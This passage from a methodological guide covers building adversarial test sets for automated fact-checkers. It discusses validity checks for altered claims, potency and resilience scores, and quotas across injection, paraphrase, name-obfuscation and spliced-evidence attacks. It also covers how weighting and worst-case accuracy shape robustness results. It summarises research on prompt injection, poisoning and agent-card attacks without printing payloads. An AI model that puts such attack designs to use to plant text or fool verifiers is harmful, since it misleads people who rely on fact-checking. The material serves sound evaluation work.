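Such weak checks let many bad items into early research. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people how strongly they agreed that an attack's edits had preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and those of GeneticAttack, another synonym program, averaged 2.70, both below the 4 that the researchers considered acceptable. LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50%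 of TextFooler's items and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

Morris and colleagues then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until people generally agreed that the meaning was preserved, and used LanguageTool to reject ungrammatical edits. The attack success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on all five datasets, including from 86.6% to 10.6% on one set of film reviews. Strict thresholds also reject some good edits, so some of the lost successes were valid.

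Chiang and Lee later examined 26,600 word replacements by a program that takes its synonyms from WordNet. Only about 20% were synonyms in the right sense, and 75% were synonyms in a different sense, like "unfastened" for "opened". These figures are approximate because software identified the senses. They also put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form in 1,039 correct news texts, and LanguageTool found an average of only 0.97 errors per text. LanguageTool found no grammatical errors in the output of the stricter version of TextFooler, but it may have missed some there too.

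These programs replaced one word at a time. Language models now write much more fluent attacks, so grammar is a smaller problem, but the meaning can still change.

### Entailment in both directions

One statement *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. If each entails the other, they mean the same thing. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, defined equivalence between an original question *q* and its rewrite *q*′ in this way:

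Equivalent(*q*, *q*′) = Entails(*q*, *q*′) and Entails(*q*′, *q*)

A language model checked entailment in both directions. Some of the attacks generated thousands of candidates, too many to check this way, so they used similarity scores during the search and ran the two-way check only on the final rewrites. A tester can do the same.

Here is the check applied to the bridge claim:

| Rewrite | Does the original entail it? | Does it entail the original? | Correct label |
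|---|---|---|---|
| The Tarrow Bridge, which opened in 1932, is the work of Ilse Varnholt. | Yes | Yes | Supported |
| Ilse Varnholt designed the Tarrow Bridge, which opened in the 1930s. | Yes | No | Supported |
| Ilse Varnholt designed the Tarrow Bridge, which opened in 1932 and cost more than the Lunden Viaduct. | No | Yes | Not enough information |
| Ilse Varnholt designed the Tarrow Bridge, which opened in 1951. | No | No | Refuted |

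The second rewrite fails the check but keeps its label, because evidence that supports a claim also supports everything the claim entails. For a refuted claim, the rewrite has to entail the original instead. Otherwise the false claim that the bridge opened in 1951 could become the true claim that it opened in the twentieth century. A claim labelled "not enough information" needs entailment in both directions. Semantic perturbation should also meet this two-way standard, whatever the label, because it is meant to preserve meaning.

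A judge needs Passage C to recognize that "Heron Span" and "Tarrow Bridge" are equivalent, so the tester must supply that passage when checking disguised names. Comparing two versions of a claim can't detect a problem in altered evidence, so this check doesn't work for most injections or for any splices.

*AdvERSEM* (Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein, 2025) used a related check for controlled changes of meaning, some of which were meant to reverse the label. GPT-4o converted each claim into a graph of who did what to whom, made one change, such as adding a negation or naming a source, and turned the graph back into a sentence. It then compared the new claim with the original. If the edit was meant to reverse the label, the new claim had to contradict the original. According to the paper, the two claims had to entail each other if the edit was meant to keep the label, but GPT-4o was prompted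 to check only whether they contradicted each other. The third rewrite in the table would pass this much weaker test.

People agreed with 23 of the 24 unchanged labels they checked, but with only 13 of the 33 reversed ones. One likely reason is that contradicting a claim reliably reverses its label only when the claim is true. "The bridge opened in 1951" and "The bridge opened in 1960" contradict each other, but both are false if it opened in another year. Some edits also changed the subject. One turned a claim about a screenwriter's date of birth into a claim that the public doubts that date, which evidence about the birth can't settle. Because agreement was poor, Dhole and colleagues built their final test set by running 20 claims through the edits and correcting the results by hand, which gave 200 items.

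### Comparing the parts of a claim

A judge that considers a whole sentence at once can overlook a missing date or a changed name. Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEval*, therefore split each claim into simple statements with four parts:

| Who or what | Relation | Object | Qualifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilse Varnholt | designed | the Tarrow Bridge | – |
| The Tarrow Bridge | opened | – | in 1932 |

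A program checks whether the rewrite still entails each original statement, with separate checks for dates, quantities and words such as "only". If any statement is lost, the rewrite is invalid. Checking entailment in this one direction is logically sufficient because all the source claims were false.

Cen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B each rewrite 400 refuted claims from FEVER in five ways, producing 4,000 rewrites. They used these to attack two verifiers, counting only claims that the verifier had correctly refuted before the rewriting. That left 375 claims for a verifier based on Gemma-7B and 331 for one based on BERT. The two success rates therefore cover different sets of claims, with at least 306 in common. A fair comparison of the verifiers would require results on only the shared claims.

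A raw success is any rewrite that made the verifier stop answering "refuted". A valid success also preserves the original false claim. These are some of the results:

| Verifier | Type of rewrite | Rewriter | Raw success rate | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Weaken or omit a detail | Mistral-7B | 78.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-7B | Weaken or omit a detail | GPT-4.1 | 41.1% | 2.1% |
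| BERT | Make the claim more complex | Mistral-7B | 90.0% | 15.1% |
| BERT | Make the claim more complex | GPT-4.1 | 57.1% | 51.7% |

The striking results in the first two rows were nearly guaranteed, since the rewriter's task was to weaken or remove the details that made the claim false. In one case, GPT-4.1 changed "Danger UXB is a desk" to "Danger UXB is a television series", which is true. The verifier correctly changed its answer, and this counted as a successful attack. The last two rows are more informative because the validity check reverses the comparison between the rewriters. Similarity scores would not have helped much with the weakened claims. GPT-4.1's raw success rate against Gemma-7B was 41.1%, and counting only successes that passed a similarity threshold of 0.65 lowered it to 40.3%.

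Cen and colleagues also had a language model repair 40 invalid successes by restoring the original claim with as few changes as possible. All 40 then passed the validity check, but only 9 still fooled the verifier.

Two people checked 400 of the rewrites by hand. The reported percentages imply that 180 (45%) were valid. The program accepted 210, of which 40 were invalid, and wrongly rejected 10 valid ones. Filtering therefore raised the validity rate from 45% to 81%. When the researchers skipped the step of splitting claims into parts, 40% of the accepted rewrites were invalid, compared with 19% when they included it.

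A low valid success rate may mean that the verifier is robust or that the rewriter produced few valid rewrites. To measure robustness, a tester should divide the number of valid rewrites that fooled the verifier by the total number of valid rewrites, not by the number of claims attacked.

### Human annotation

The most reliable check is to have people relabel the items from the system's exact input, without seeing the assigned label. Morris and colleagues advise asking people directly whether a rewording kept the meaning, rather than how similar the texts are, because people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words.

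At least two people should label each item, so that the tester can measure how consistent they are. Simple agreement is misleading when most items are valid, because two people who always answered "valid" would agree every time. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people each call 80 of 100 items valid and agree on 90. They would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of items by chance, so κ = (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

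Cen and colleagues' two annotators reached an agreement score of 0.84 on validity. Sharma and colleagues compared their language-model judge with two people on 150 examples and got agreement scores of 0.68 and 0.64 on equivalence. A judge with that level of agreement is useful for a first pass but shouldn't make the final decision.

High agreement doesn't rule out a shared mistake. For the FEVER 2.0 contest, Kim and Allan wrote claims about matters that Wikipedia describes as unclear, such as whether a mathematician proved a theorem named after him, and labelled them "not enough information". The organisers accepted 3 of 20 and rejected the rest for wrong labels. Two annotators following Kim and Allan's reasoning would probably have agreed on most of these claims, so at least one annotator should have had no part in writing the items.

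Checking a sample takes less work than checking every item, but it only estimates the validity rate. With a sample of 100 items and a rate of 70%, the margin of error is about 9 points, and most of the faulty items remain in the set.

### Potency and resilience

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, proposed two scores in 2019 that include correctness in the calculation. *Potency* measures the strength of an attack:

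potency = *c* × the average of (1 − *f*) over all systems

*Resilience* measures how well a system withstands several attacks:

resilience = (the sum of *c* × *f* over all attacks) / (the sum of *c* over all attacks)

In both formulas, *f* is a system's score on an attack's items, and *c* is the fraction of those items that are grammatical, correctly labelled and within the task's rules. The fraction *c* is close to the validity rate.

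The researchers tested six fact-checking systems. These are the results for two of the attacks and for unmodified claims:

| Items | Average error rate | Correct items | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic paraphrases | 65.6% | 34.0% | 22.3% |
| Handwritten rules | 63.2% | 89.5% | 56.5% |
| Unmodified claims | 44.8% | 97.0% | 43.5% |

The paraphrases caused the most errors but had the lowest potency of any attack in the study, below even that of ordinary claims. One system scored 56.4% on the rule-based claims and 44.2% on the paraphrases, for a plain average of 50.3%. Its resilience to these two attacks is higher, at (0.895 × 56.4 + 0.34 × 44.2)/(0.895 + 0.34) = 53.0%, because the paraphrases are weighted less.

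The scoring affected the order of the teams in FEVER 2.0. Kim and Allan's claims caused an average error rate of 79.7%, slightly above the 78.8% implied by TMLab's published figures. But only 64.7% of Kim and Allan's claims were correct, compared with 84.8% of TMLab's. TMLab won with a potency of 66.8%, and Kim and Allan came third with 51.5%.

These scores discourage careless attacks, but they don't remove the bias. In the first example, where the true accuracy was 90% and the measured score 69%, potency would be 0.7 × 0.31 = 22%, although valid items that the system got wrong make up only 7% of the set. With a single attack, *c* cancels out of the resilience formula, which leaves the biased 69%. With several attacks, resilience gives less weight to attacks with many faulty items but still counts the faulty items. It is better to leave them out, which Thorne and colleagues could do in the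 contest because the organisers had annotated every claim. Their breakdown by attack type includes only the correct claims.

### When validity differs between attack types

The share of valid examples can vary greatly within one test set. In Kim and Allan's entry, the organisers accepted 36 of the 47 template-generated claims about the sizes of places, but only 3 of the 20 "unclear" claims. In *AdvERSEM*, the automatic filter kept 65–76% (depending on the type of edit) of the edits meant to preserve a FEVER claim's label, but only 25% of those meant to reverse it by adding or removing an adverb.

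Now suppose a system is equally good at handling all four attack types, with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2 for each. The validity rates below are invented:

| Attack type | Validity rate | Measured accuracy | Accuracy on valid items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 95% | 86.5% | 90% |
| Semantic perturbation | 85% | 79.5% | 90% |
| Name obfuscation | 80% | 76.0% | 90% |
| Spliced evidence | 60% | 62.0% | 90% |

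The system appears 24.5 points worse at splices than at injections only because some items are faulty. Its developers might spend months trying to fix a weakness that doesn't exist. Faulty labels can also hide a real weakness if the harder attack type has cleaner labels.

The value of *b* may also differ between types. It is low for careful systems when a disguised name no longer identifies anyone, because they answer "not enough information" and are marked wrong. It may be high when a synonym slightly changes a claim, because many systems will miss the change and be marked correct.

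Each attack type therefore needs its own validity rate, based on checks that suit it. Two-way entailment is a good first filter for semantic perturbations and obfuscated names, but for injections and splices, people need to check the complete input. With 250 items of each type and the rates in the table, removing the faulty items would leave about 238 injections but only 150 splices, so the tester would have to replace them to restore equal shares.

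## Assembling the set at equal shares

To get 250 valid items of each type, a tester must draft more than 250 of most types, because some drafts will fail the label checks. The tester also needs enough suitable source items. A claim that names nothing specific has no name to disguise, and a splice needs a second passage that readers could confuse with the first. These limits determine whether equal shares are possible, and they can make attack types hard to compare even at equal shares.

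### The procedure

1. Collect source items. Give each one an identifier, and record its label, its passages and any other items that use the same passages.
2. Divide the source items into a development set and a test set before altering any of them, keeping items that share passages together. Every later version of an item stays in the same set.
3. Mark which attack types each test item can take.
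4. Set a quota for each attack type, and divide it among the labels in the same proportions for every type.
5. Draft a small trial batch of each type to estimate its validity rate. Divide the quota by this rate and round up to get the number of drafts.
6. Start with the scarcest attack type, meaning the one that needs the largest fraction of its eligible source items. Choose its items at random from those eligible, then move on to the next scarcest.
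7. Generate the drafts, and check each one's label and readability.
8. Replace each reject with a draft from an unused source item that has the same label. Continue until every quota is full, and keep a record of the rejects.
9. If a type has too many valid items, remove the extra ones at random. Store each remaining item with its clean version.

The second step is easy to get wrong. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used a small pilot sample to predict how noisy a benchmark score would be, and checked the predictions on held-out data. Some of the maths questions came in up to three difficulty levels, and Qiu at first split each level separately into pilot and held-out data, so most or all of the roughly 35 original questions in the pilot also appeared in the held-out data at another level. Aarnes and Setty avoided this by altering claims only after the dataset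 was split, so every variant stayed with its source.

Software errors can also hide which items share a source. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how prompt wording affects AI judges, describes a script that missed the field identifying each item's source, so it treated related items as independent in two of the benchmark's tasks. The corrected script stops if it can't read that field, which is a sensible safeguard here too.

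The test set needs a quota for each label because fact-checkers mostly publish refutations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) took 190 claims in each of four languages from a collection of real fact-checks. Of the English claims, 181 were refuted, and no claim in any language was supported. A system that always answered "refuted" would score 95% in English.

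Items labelled "not enough information" are a poor fit for name obfuscation, so a simple arrangement is to use 125 supported and 125 refuted items in each type and keep items with the third label in a separate set. This excludes some of the most interesting splices, such as the claim that Brandt succeeded Varnholt, from the main score.

Replacing rejects works best in batches. *MIRAGE* (2026), a paper on injections hidden in phone screenshots, describes a program that first gives every combination of attack goal and screen region an equal budget. After each batch, it shifts more of the budget to combinations that are behind. It later trims those that are ahead and makes one more attempt at any combination where no item passed the checks.

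### Do the source items go far enough?

Suppose the test set has 1,500 source items. All can take a semantic perturbation or an injection, but only 900 have a name that can be obfuscated and only 500 have evidence that can be spliced. The validity rates come from a trial batch.

| Attack type | Eligible source items | Validity rate | Drafts needed for 250 valid items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spliced evidence | 500 | 60% | 417 |
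| Name obfuscation | 900 | 80% | 313 |
| Semantic perturbation | 1,500 | 70% | 358 |
| Injection | 1,500 | 100% | 250 |
| Total | | | 1,338 |

The total is below the 1,500 available items, but one type could still run short because the same source item may be eligible for several types. In the worst case, all 500 items suitable for splicing also have usable names. Splicing then takes 417 of the 900 named items and leaves 483, enough for the 313 name obfuscation drafts. After both types are filled, 770 items remain for semantic perturbation and injection, which need 608, leaving 162 spare.

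The order of assignment matters because assigning the semantic perturbations and injections first would use up about 203 of the 500 items suitable for splicing, leaving only 297 of the 417 needed for splicing. *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs* (2025) similarly suggests attempting rare alterations of a program before common ones.

Suppose that only 700 items have usable names. In the worst case, splicing uses all but 283 of them, and name obfuscation would then yield about 226 valid items, 24 short of the quota. Changing the order can't help in that case, because the two attack types together need 730 source items and only 700 are suitable for either. In general, the plan works only if every group of attack types needs no more drafts than there are different source items suitable for at least one type in the group. Here, the tester can avoid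 the shortage by splicing items that have no usable name, if at least 30 of those are suitable.

Otherwise, the tester can lower the quota to 240 for every type, which requires exactly 700 source items for splices and names together. Alternatively, the tester can reuse the source items of the 167 rejected splices for a different attack, since rejected drafts never enter the test set. Both options are better than accepting doubtful aliases to reach 250, which would fill the quota with invalid items.

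The same calculation applies to each label. If only 200 of the 500 items suitable for splicing are refuted claims, they will yield about 120 valid splices, 5 short of the 125 needed.

These draft counts are also averages, so a tester who makes exactly 417 splices has about an even chance of getting 250 valid ones. Making about 445 splices, 328 name obfuscations and 378 semantic perturbations would give each type roughly a 95% chance of reaching 250. With 250 injections, the total is 1,401 drafts, which still fits. Assuming that every injection is valid is optimistic, but at 95% validity the tester would need only 14 more drafts.

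The trial batch matters because validity rates vary widely between projects. *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of falsified scientific answers, reports that people accepted 58% of the edits that negated a statement and 57% of those that replaced a name or term. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept about 86% of the altered spreadsheets and data files in *TrustDABench* after expert review, but automatic checks had already removed the worst drafts. The validity rate for *Adversarial GLUE* was around 10%, and at that rate 250 valid items would take about 2,500 drafts.

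### Uneven eligibility in published test sets

Two older datasets show how hard it is to balance attack types once the examples have been created. Both were built to test models such as BERT, so their scores have little relevance to current systems, but the problems of assembling a test set are the same.

In *BioNLI*, Bastan, Surdeanu and Balasubramanian (2022) altered the concluding sentences of biomedical abstracts in nine ways so that the experiments no longer supported them. All 2,000 conclusions in the test set could have their two main substances swapped. Only 314 had a number that could be replaced with another from the abstract, and only 15 yielded an item in which a main substance was replaced with another of the same type from the abstract. In the development set, 5.7% of the conclusions could take only two of the nine alterations, and none could take all nine.

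Bastan and colleagues also made a more balanced training set by limiting each rule-based alteration to 500 examples. The cap couldn't enlarge the smallest groups, so the rule-based groups still ranged from 80 to 452 examples. Training on this set raised the better model's score on the 15-item test group from 50% to 67%, but this is weak evidence that balancing helped because the difference is only two or three items.

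*Adversarial GLUE* (2021) ran automatic attacks against three models and kept only examples that fooled all three. It rejected word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words, and for sentence-level edits it kept the examples most similar to the originals. Five people then labelled each remaining example, which stayed in the set only if at least four agreed and their label matched the original label.

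Handwritten examples and added distractions skipped this filtering because the makers already considered them valid. The makers sampled these attacks to match the average size and label mix of the filtered ones. The filtered attacks themselves remained uneven, with between 324 and 933 examples for each of the five kinds of word-level edit. The filtering also made the groups harder to compare, since the automatic examples had to fool three models and the others apparently did not.

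*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes a dataset with exact quotas for attacks on agent cards, the files in which AI agents advertise their abilities to other agents. The researchers chose 60 harmless cards at random from 310 they had found online and altered each in ten ways, such as adding instructions or exaggerated claims. This gave 600 attacks, 60 of each type, with the 60 original cards as controls. Exact quotas were easy because an attacker controls the whole text of a card, so every attack could be applied to every card.

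Some researchers reject equal quotas. Shi and colleagues let the sizes of their 19 groups vary because equal sizes would have required invalid or unnatural changes to many source tasks. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, each attack's frequency also depends on how many scenarios it fits. The overall results therefore cover only the valid combinations of scenario and attack.

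This is a good objection to forcing scarce attacks onto unsuitable items, but a tester can also equalise the shares by discarding items from the common types, which makes the test set smaller. Aarnes and Setty's test set has 1,434 claims with rewritten numbers but only 143 with negated ones. Reducing all six types to 143 would leave 858 of 5,296 items. Discarding that much data is hard to justify if the common types matter more to the user.

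### One attack per source item, or all four

In a *partitioned design*, each source item receives one attack type, as in the worked example, while in a *crossed design* each receives all four. Both can produce 1,000 perturbed items, but they suit different purposes. The margins below assume that the system answers 70% of each type correctly and that results for different versions of the same source item correlate at 0.5.

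| | Partitioned | Crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Source items in the final set | 1,000 | 250 |
| Runs per system, including clean versions | 2,000 | 1,250 |
| Margin of error on overall accuracy | 2.8 points | 4.5 points |
| Margin of error on the difference between two types | 8.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Can it measure worst-case accuracy? | No | Yes |

The overall score is less precise in the crossed design because the four versions of an item are not independent, just as paraphrases of one injection are not. Qiu measured an extreme case, using maths questions made by changing the details in templates. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points with 100 questions from 100 templates, and 9.2 with ten questions from each of ten templates. Standard 95% intervals that treated the ten questions from each template as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time.

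Comparisons between attack types are more precise in the crossed design because each source item serves as its own control. The crossed design also shows whether a system fails on the same source items under different attacks. This overlap determines the system's *worst-case accuracy*, the fraction of source items it answers correctly under every attack. If a system scores 70% on each type, its worst-case accuracy could be anything from 0% to 70%, and a partitioned set can't narrow that range.

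The main difficulty is finding source items that can take all four attacks. In the example there are at most 500, and if failures are independent, all four drafts are valid for only 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 1.0 = 33.6% of them. That gives 168 complete sets, short of the 250 needed. Drafting the splices first and dropping each source item at its first failure would reduce the work from 2,000 drafts to about 1,208. A second attempt at each failed draft could raise the yield to about 367 sets, but only if the failures were due to chance and not to a lasting obstacle, such as a name that has no good alias.

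Published crossed sets are often small. *EviScope* (2026) describes a test with 40 questions and four versions of the evidence for each, small enough for two people to review all 160 items. With 40 source items, however, worst-case accuracy could have a margin of error of about 15 points. In the agent-card test, the best AI judge caught 97.0% of the 600 attacks and wrongly flagged one of the 60 control cards (1.7%).

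In a partially crossed set, each source item receives every attack it can take, so some items have more versions than others. Items with many versions count more in the average, so Shi and colleagues also report a loss that averages over each source question first. Under worst-case accuracy, an item with eight versions has more chances to fail than an item with two.

For most purposes, the best plan is probably a partitioned set for the main score and a smaller crossed set for worst-case accuracy.

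### Clean versions of the same items

Attack types are hard to compare in a partitioned design because the items eligible for each type may differ in difficulty before they are altered. Items suitable for splicing come with two easily confused passages, which may make them harder. Items with usable names may be about better-known subjects, which could make them easier. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because the tester can choose only from the items eligible for each type.

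The remedy is to run the system on the clean version of every item and calculate the drop separately for each type. Here are invented results for two types:

| Attack type | Accuracy on clean versions | Accuracy under attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic perturbation | 94% | 84% | 10 points |
| Spliced evidence | 82% | 72% | 10 points |

Accuracy under attack is 12 points lower for splicing, but the clean versions already differed by the same amount. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends this kind of paired comparison because it controls for the difficulty of individual questions. A clean average from a different sample, such as all 1,500 source items, would not control for this. The tester should also use the same prompt and software for both versions, or a formatting change could look like an effect of the attack.

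Subtracting the clean accuracy is only a partial correction, because an attack may do more damage on harder questions. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed one step in a model's written reasoning, had the model continue from there and recorded how often it reached a wrong answer. They used only questions the model had originally answered correctly. At first, they altered numbers and operations only in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and used misleading text only in harder tests, including BIG-Bench Hard. The error rates were 3.9% on GSM8K and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, but either the type of change or the difficulty of the questions could have caused the difference.

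They then tested the missing combinations. Misleading text caused errors 6.5% of the time on GSM8K, and altered numbers caused errors 64.5% of the time on BIG-Bench Hard's arithmetic problems. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of change. This probably understates the importance of type, which seems to have mattered little on easy problems but a great deal on hard ones. On the computational parts of BIG-Bench Hard, which include the same arithmetic task, misleading text caused errors only 18.6–24.2% of the time.

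A fairer comparison of attack types would use only source items eligible for all four and assign each item to a type at random. In the example, 500 such items would yield 93 valid items of each type. But the margin of error on a difference between two types would be about 13 points, so the comparison would detect only large differences.

### Equal counts and unequal strength

Equal shares control how many attacks of each type a set contains, but not how strong they are. Shah altered the evidence for the same claims in four ways, each at 40% and 70% severity. With the original German evidence, Llama 3.1 8B was 70.5% accurate. At 40% severity, its accuracy was 66.8% when random sentences replaced some of the evidence, 49.5% when Shah deleted sentences at random, and 30.5% when edits changed important details in the sentences most relevant to the claim.

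The counts and nominal severity were equal, but the drops ranged from about 4 to 40 points. Some of that difference may come from the labels, because Shah counted only "refuted" as correct, even though deleting or changing the decisive sentence can make another answer reasonable.

There is no natural way to equalise strength across the four attack types. A disguised name may change two words, an injection may add ten, and a splice may replace a whole passage. A limit of two changed words would allow most name changes but rule out nearly all splices.

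It is more practical to define levels of strength within each type and fix their proportions in advance. For names, a mild item might use an official alias found in the evidence, and a severe one might use a description that requires two passages to resolve. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), which tests the physical consistency of AI-generated scenes as the viewpoint moves, documents quotas of this kind. Each of its nine types of movement has 120 or 200 cases, split among four levels in the ratio 50:35:10:5. Each level should still have separate results, because a "severe" alias and a "severe" splice may not be equally difficult.

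A tester could instead adjust the items of each type until a reference system scored, say, 70% on all four. This would prevent one type from being much too easy, but the test could no longer show which attack types the reference system is most vulnerable to, because the items would have been chosen to make its scores equal.

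## Why equal shares can distort measured robustness

A summary score over the four attack types is a weighted average:

*S* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*a*<sub>3</sub> + *w*<sub>4</sub>*a*<sub>4</sub>

Here *a*<sub>1</sub> is the accuracy on the first attack type, *w*<sub>1</sub> is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. If a tester divides the number of correct answers by the number of items, equal shares set each weight to a quarter. The tester has then in effect judged the four attacks equally important, perhaps without noticing.

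### A change of weights can change the winner

Here are invented accuracies for two systems, in percent:

| | Semantic perturbation | Injection | Name obfuscation | Spliced evidence | Score, equal weights | Score, weights 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 50 | 85 | 75 | 75.0 | 63.5 |
| System B | 78 | 74 | 72 | 72 | 74.0 | 73.8 |

With equal weights, A wins by a point. With the second set of weights, B wins by more than 10 points. Those weights might suit a fact-checker that reads open web pages, where planted text is the main worry. A much smaller change would also put B ahead. If injections count for more than 28% of the score and the other three types share the rest equally, B beats A.

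If one system is better on every type, no choice of weights can reverse the order. New weights can change a system's score by at most the amount of weight moved multiplied by the gap between its best and worst accuracies. The second set moves 0.35 of the weight to injections. A's accuracies span 40 points, so its score could change by at most 14 points, and it changes by 11.5. B's span 6 points, so its score could change by at most 2.1, and it changes by 0.2.

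In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) found a similar pattern in ordinary benchmarks. They tested 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, divided each benchmark into groups of questions that a model responded to in similar ways, and measured how evenly the model performed across the groups. Then they removed questions that were very similar to others, which reduced the influence of the largest groups. Scores hardly moved where performance was even but shifted substantially on uneven benchmarks such as PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions.

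Their measure of evenness, HARMONY, runs from 0 to 1, and they recommend reporting it next to accuracy. With only four attack types it is less useful, and the four accuracies themselves are more informative, because HARMONY measures each group's distance from the average relative to the system's own typical spread. By their formula, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.74, a small difference given that A's accuracies span 40 points and B's span 6.

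### When real attacks come in a different mix

If the weights match each attack type's share of attacks in real use, the score estimates the system's accuracy on those attacks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) applies this idea to harmful requests by multiplying a model's failure rate in each category of harm by how common that category is in practice. Refusal rates were similar across categories, but the estimated frequency of real failures varied greatly, because a 1% failure rate produces far more failures in a common category than in a rare one.

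A tester may also want to weight errors by severity. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) did this for a system that answers questions about building rules. It gave questions about threats to life a weight of 3, questions about compliance 2 and general questions 1. Across 97 runs, the weights changed the error rate by about 4%. They could have changed it by about 17%, but the errors were only slightly concentrated on the dangerous questions.

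Rankings can also be fairly stable when the weights change. *α³-SecBench* (2026), a security benchmark for AI agents that control drones, combines scores for security, resilience and trust. Raising the weight of resilience from 0.35 to 0.5 left Gemini 2.5 Flash in first place, but GLM-4.6 and Nova 2 Lite replaced two versions of GPT-5.2 in second and third. It therefore makes sense to calculate a score under several plausible sets of weights to see whether the choice matters.

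Past attack frequencies may not last, however. If a fact-checker becomes good at resisting planted text, the people trying to fool it have a reason to switch to another kind of attack.

### When the attacker can choose

An attacker who knew how system A performs would use only injections, which would reduce its accuracy to 50%, its lowest for any attack type. The most effective single type against B would reduce its accuracy to 72%. An attacker who can choose a different attack for each claim does at least as much damage, so the relevant measure for that attacker is worst-case accuracy.

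The average says little about worst-case accuracy. Suppose that each of four attacks defeats 20% of the source items, so that average accuracy is 80%. With ten source items, each attack defeats two, but these may be the same two every time or a different two:

| Attack type | Items defeated, full overlap | Items defeated, no overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic perturbation | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Injection | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
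| Name obfuscation | 1, 2 | 5, 6 |
| Spliced evidence | 1, 2 | 7, 8 |
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 80% | 20% |

If the failures are independent, worst-case accuracy is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. In general, it is at most the lowest accuracy on any type and at least 100% minus the sum of the four failure rates (or zero, if that sum exceeds 100%).

A partitioned set can't show which pattern holds, because each source item receives only one attack.

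The lowest accuracy on any one type doesn't show which system is more robust either. B's lowest accuracy is 22 points higher than A's, but if failures are independent, worst-case accuracy is 28.7% for A and 29.9% for B. An attacker who can choose the type of attack for each claim benefits from all four of B's moderate weaknesses.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) measured the gap between average-case and worst-case error in image recognition. It tested 16 image classifiers, all trained to resist attacks, on nine types of alteration, such as shifting pixels or changing colours, each at 20 strengths. It defines the average case as the expected error when the attacker's mix of attacks is known, and the worst case as the highest error under any single attack.

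Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so each classifier's accuracy against an attack was divided by that of a reference model trained against that attack. A score of 100 means the classifier did as well as the reference model. The highest average score was 67.76, but the highest worst-case score was only 3.30. The three classifiers with the highest worst-case scores ranked fourth, fifth and sixth by average score.

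Improving the average score did not reliably improve the worst-case score. When Dai and colleagues trained one kind of classifier for longer, its average score generally rose while its worst-case score fell. Extra training data raised the average but left the worst case about the same. According to their slide presentation, attacks that move pixels around generally determined the worst-case scores, so these scores mostly reflected one family of attacks.

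*Auto-ART* (2026) reports a smaller gap for ten image classifiers. Researchers usually test such models with one way of limiting how much an attack may change the pixels. Testing with several ways lowered measured robustness by 12.3 points on average and by 23.5 points in the worst case.

Averaging can also give full credit for an attack that never worked. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, tested a model that detects intrusions from records of network traffic. It was 99.3% accurate on 1,000 unaltered records. These are its accuracies under four attacks that aimed for any wrong answer and had to produce valid records:

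| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A2PM | 11.3% |
| HopSkipJump | 57.3% |
| Boundary Attack | 90.1% |
| Zeroth Order Optimization | 99.3% |

The four results average 64.5%, which doesn't describe any of them. The last attack changed no answers. It works by estimating how the model's output responds to tiny changes in the input, but the output of a model built from decision trees usually doesn't respond to them. That is probably why the attack failed, and if so, the result reflects an unsuitable attack more than a robust model. Without this attack, the average would be 52.9%.

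Silva and colleagues combine accuracy with two other measures into a score out of 100. The model scored 65 when they averaged over attacks, which is "robust" on their scale, and 13 when they used the most effective attack for each measure, which is "not robust". For a system that intruders will study before they attack it, "not robust" is a much better guide.

Worst-case measures can also distort robustness, because they fall as the tester adds attacks. If each attack independently defeats 20% of items, worst-case accuracy is 51% with three attacks and 4% with fifteen. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), an injection benchmark, counts a case as broken if any attack succeeds, but each of its 90 cases has at most 3 attacks with one kind of goal and up to 15 with other goals. It also compares the two groups using the same number of attacks per case.

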